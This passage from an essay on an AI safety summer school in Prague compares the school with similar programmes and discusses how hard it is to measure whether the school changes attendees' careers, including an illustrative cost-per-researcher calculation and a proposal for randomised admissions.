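The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* appears most similar to the Prague school, and the foundation's Lewis Hammond taught at the 2025 edition in Prague. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The foundation planned its 2026 school for Canada, so it isn't a European alternative for that year. Its admissions also work very differently. Applicants had to submit a piece of their own writing on cooperative AI from the previous two years, and most of those who passed that stage would then complete a full application. The foundation advised people without such work to start with its online course.

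Participants there present their research and get feedback on it. The foundation put more weight on practical projects than in earlier years. The fee, which covers a hotel room and most meals, is £275 for students and independent researchers and £550 for working professionals, with waivers for those who can't afford it. The Prague school, by contrast, comes earlier in a career, and its organizers recommend some knowledge of alignment but don't ask for a record of work in it.

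Epistea also ran a longer event, the pilot of its Prague Fall Season, which hosted 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors between September and December 2022. Epistea argued that big conferences bring the right people to a city for too short a time, and that a longer season lets them start working together. The same criticism applies to a four-day school. But the season was mainly about rationality and how groups form beliefs, so it offered no obvious next step to a participant who left the school wanting to do alignment research.

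Epistea also handled money for a larger event, the 2025 ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Epistea for the conference, totaling $326,630, nearly three times what the LTFF gave the school that year. The grant record doesn't give a venue, so the conference may not have been in Prague.

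The school's cheapest competitor is the online seminar, which needs no venue. In the summer of 2021, a group in Cambridge ran one on AGI safety for 168 participants, about as many as the school planned for in 2022. It had 28 facilitators, or one for every six participants. An online seminar can spread reading and discussion over weeks, which probably helps people remember more, but it doesn't let beginners have lunch with someone from an AI company.

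### Evidence of effect

Attendance is easier to show than any effect the school had on what people did afterward. Bereska, for instance, mentions attending in 2024, but we can't tell from that whether four days in Prague made any difference to his work. The attendee who described the first edition took the lectures seriously enough to write them up and have Filan comment on the draft, but also wrote that the memories were fading after three days and doubted how much would last.

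Nobody seems to have published a survey of the school's participants or followed their careers. Even if they had, the numbers would be hard to interpret because of selection. Someone who reads alignment forums, already knows machine learning and gives up part of July for lectures on misaligned AI is quite likely to enter the field anyway. Suppose that a share p₁ of participants later work on alignment, and that a share p₀ of the same people would have done so without the school. If the grant per place is g, then the grant money spent for each additional researcher is

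g / (p₁ − p₀)

With g at $960, an effect of five percentage points means about $19,000 per additional researcher, which most funders would consider a bargain. An effect of one point means $96,000. Both are compatible with a school whose former participants all seem to be doing well, since p₁ could be 40% in either case. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

Funders have mostly relied on judgment. The closest the LTFF comes to a published argument is Asya Bergal's case for a different event, a retreat for the winners of a contest on an alignment problem. Bergal wrote that retreats, especially with professionals present, "have a strong track record of getting people more involved with this work". The report contains no figures to support this. Bergal also argued that the winners were already unusually likely to contribute. That is a sensible reason to fund a retreat, but it makes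 a good outcome weaker evidence that the retreat helped, because the winners might have contributed anyway. The argument only partly applies to the school, because the retreat was small, its participants led most of it, and they had already done some alignment work.

The PIBBSS organizers tried harder to measure their results. They judged that 6 to 10 of their 20 fellows made interesting progress and that the program made a real difference to 12, mainly because many had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. These are the organizers' own estimates, and they said it was too early to know whether fellows would stay in the field. But their reasoning suggests that a school could have the most effect on newcomers with a strong technical background, who have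 a lower p₀ than regular readers of alignment forums. A place may therefore have made the most difference to the people Gavenčiak was still looking for in June 2025.

Counting research output can credit a programme with work it did little to produce. The school has no list of output like the one AI Safety Camp keeps for its teams. That list includes a blog post by Kulveit, from the Prague camp, on how human minds might consist of many parts. According to a note beside the entry, the post probably owed little to the camp because Kulveit was busy with other things during the retreat. A 61-year-old participant at a later camp was very grateful to have learned and made contacts, as they had hoped, and then asked, "But what use am I to AI alignment?"

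The case for a short course is strongest where experienced researchers are scarce. The PIBBSS organizers named mentorship as a bottleneck. A mentor can guide only a few people through a summer, while a lecturer can reach a hundred in an afternoon, in person or by video. The organizers also found that fellows with little research experience struggled without more structure. A few days of lectures beforehand might help such people, or let them find out quickly that they would rather do something else.

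The doubts are about whether the school leads to anything afterward. In a comment on the camp's 2018 announcement, the reader who had asked about public funds said that effective altruists should pay for such programs only with evidence that they do better than ordinary academic research. One supporter compared the programs to an early investment, which is cheap only before it has a record of success. That was a fair answer in 2018, but it is much weaker now that the school has announced six editions and planned for 400 participants in three of them, because the organizers could ask many past participants what they did afterward.

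When there are more suitable applicants than places, the organizers could learn a lot by choosing at random among the borderline cases and asking everyone in the draw two years later what they are working on. In a year like 2025, when places were still free in late June, this would mean turning away people they had room for.
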